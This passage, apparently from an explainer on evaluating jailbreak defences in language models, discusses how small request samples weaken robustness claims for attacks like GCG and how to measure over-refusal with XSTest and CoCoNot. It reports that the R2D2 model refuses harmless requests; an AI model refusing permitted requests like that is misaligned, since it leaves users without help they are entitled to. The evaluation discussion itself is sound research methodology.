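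But small samples are much better for refuting robustness than for establishing it. GCG succeeded five times against one of the same two models and three times against the other, which is no evidence of a difference. Beyer and colleagues suggest using a small fixed set of requests during development and the full set for a paper's main claims.

### Refusing harmless requests

R2D2 tends to refuse harmless commands. A model that went further and refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Unlike with the other errors, this score would be correct, because the model does resist the attacks. But it wouldn't show that the model had become useless.

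General ability tests may not reveal the problem, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous. The evaluator needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to stab a balloon. XSTest, a common collection, has 250 of them. In the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models answered 232 and 222 correctly, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.12). A newer collection, CoCoNot, has 1,306. Since each request needs only one answer and no attack, even a small research group can run them all.
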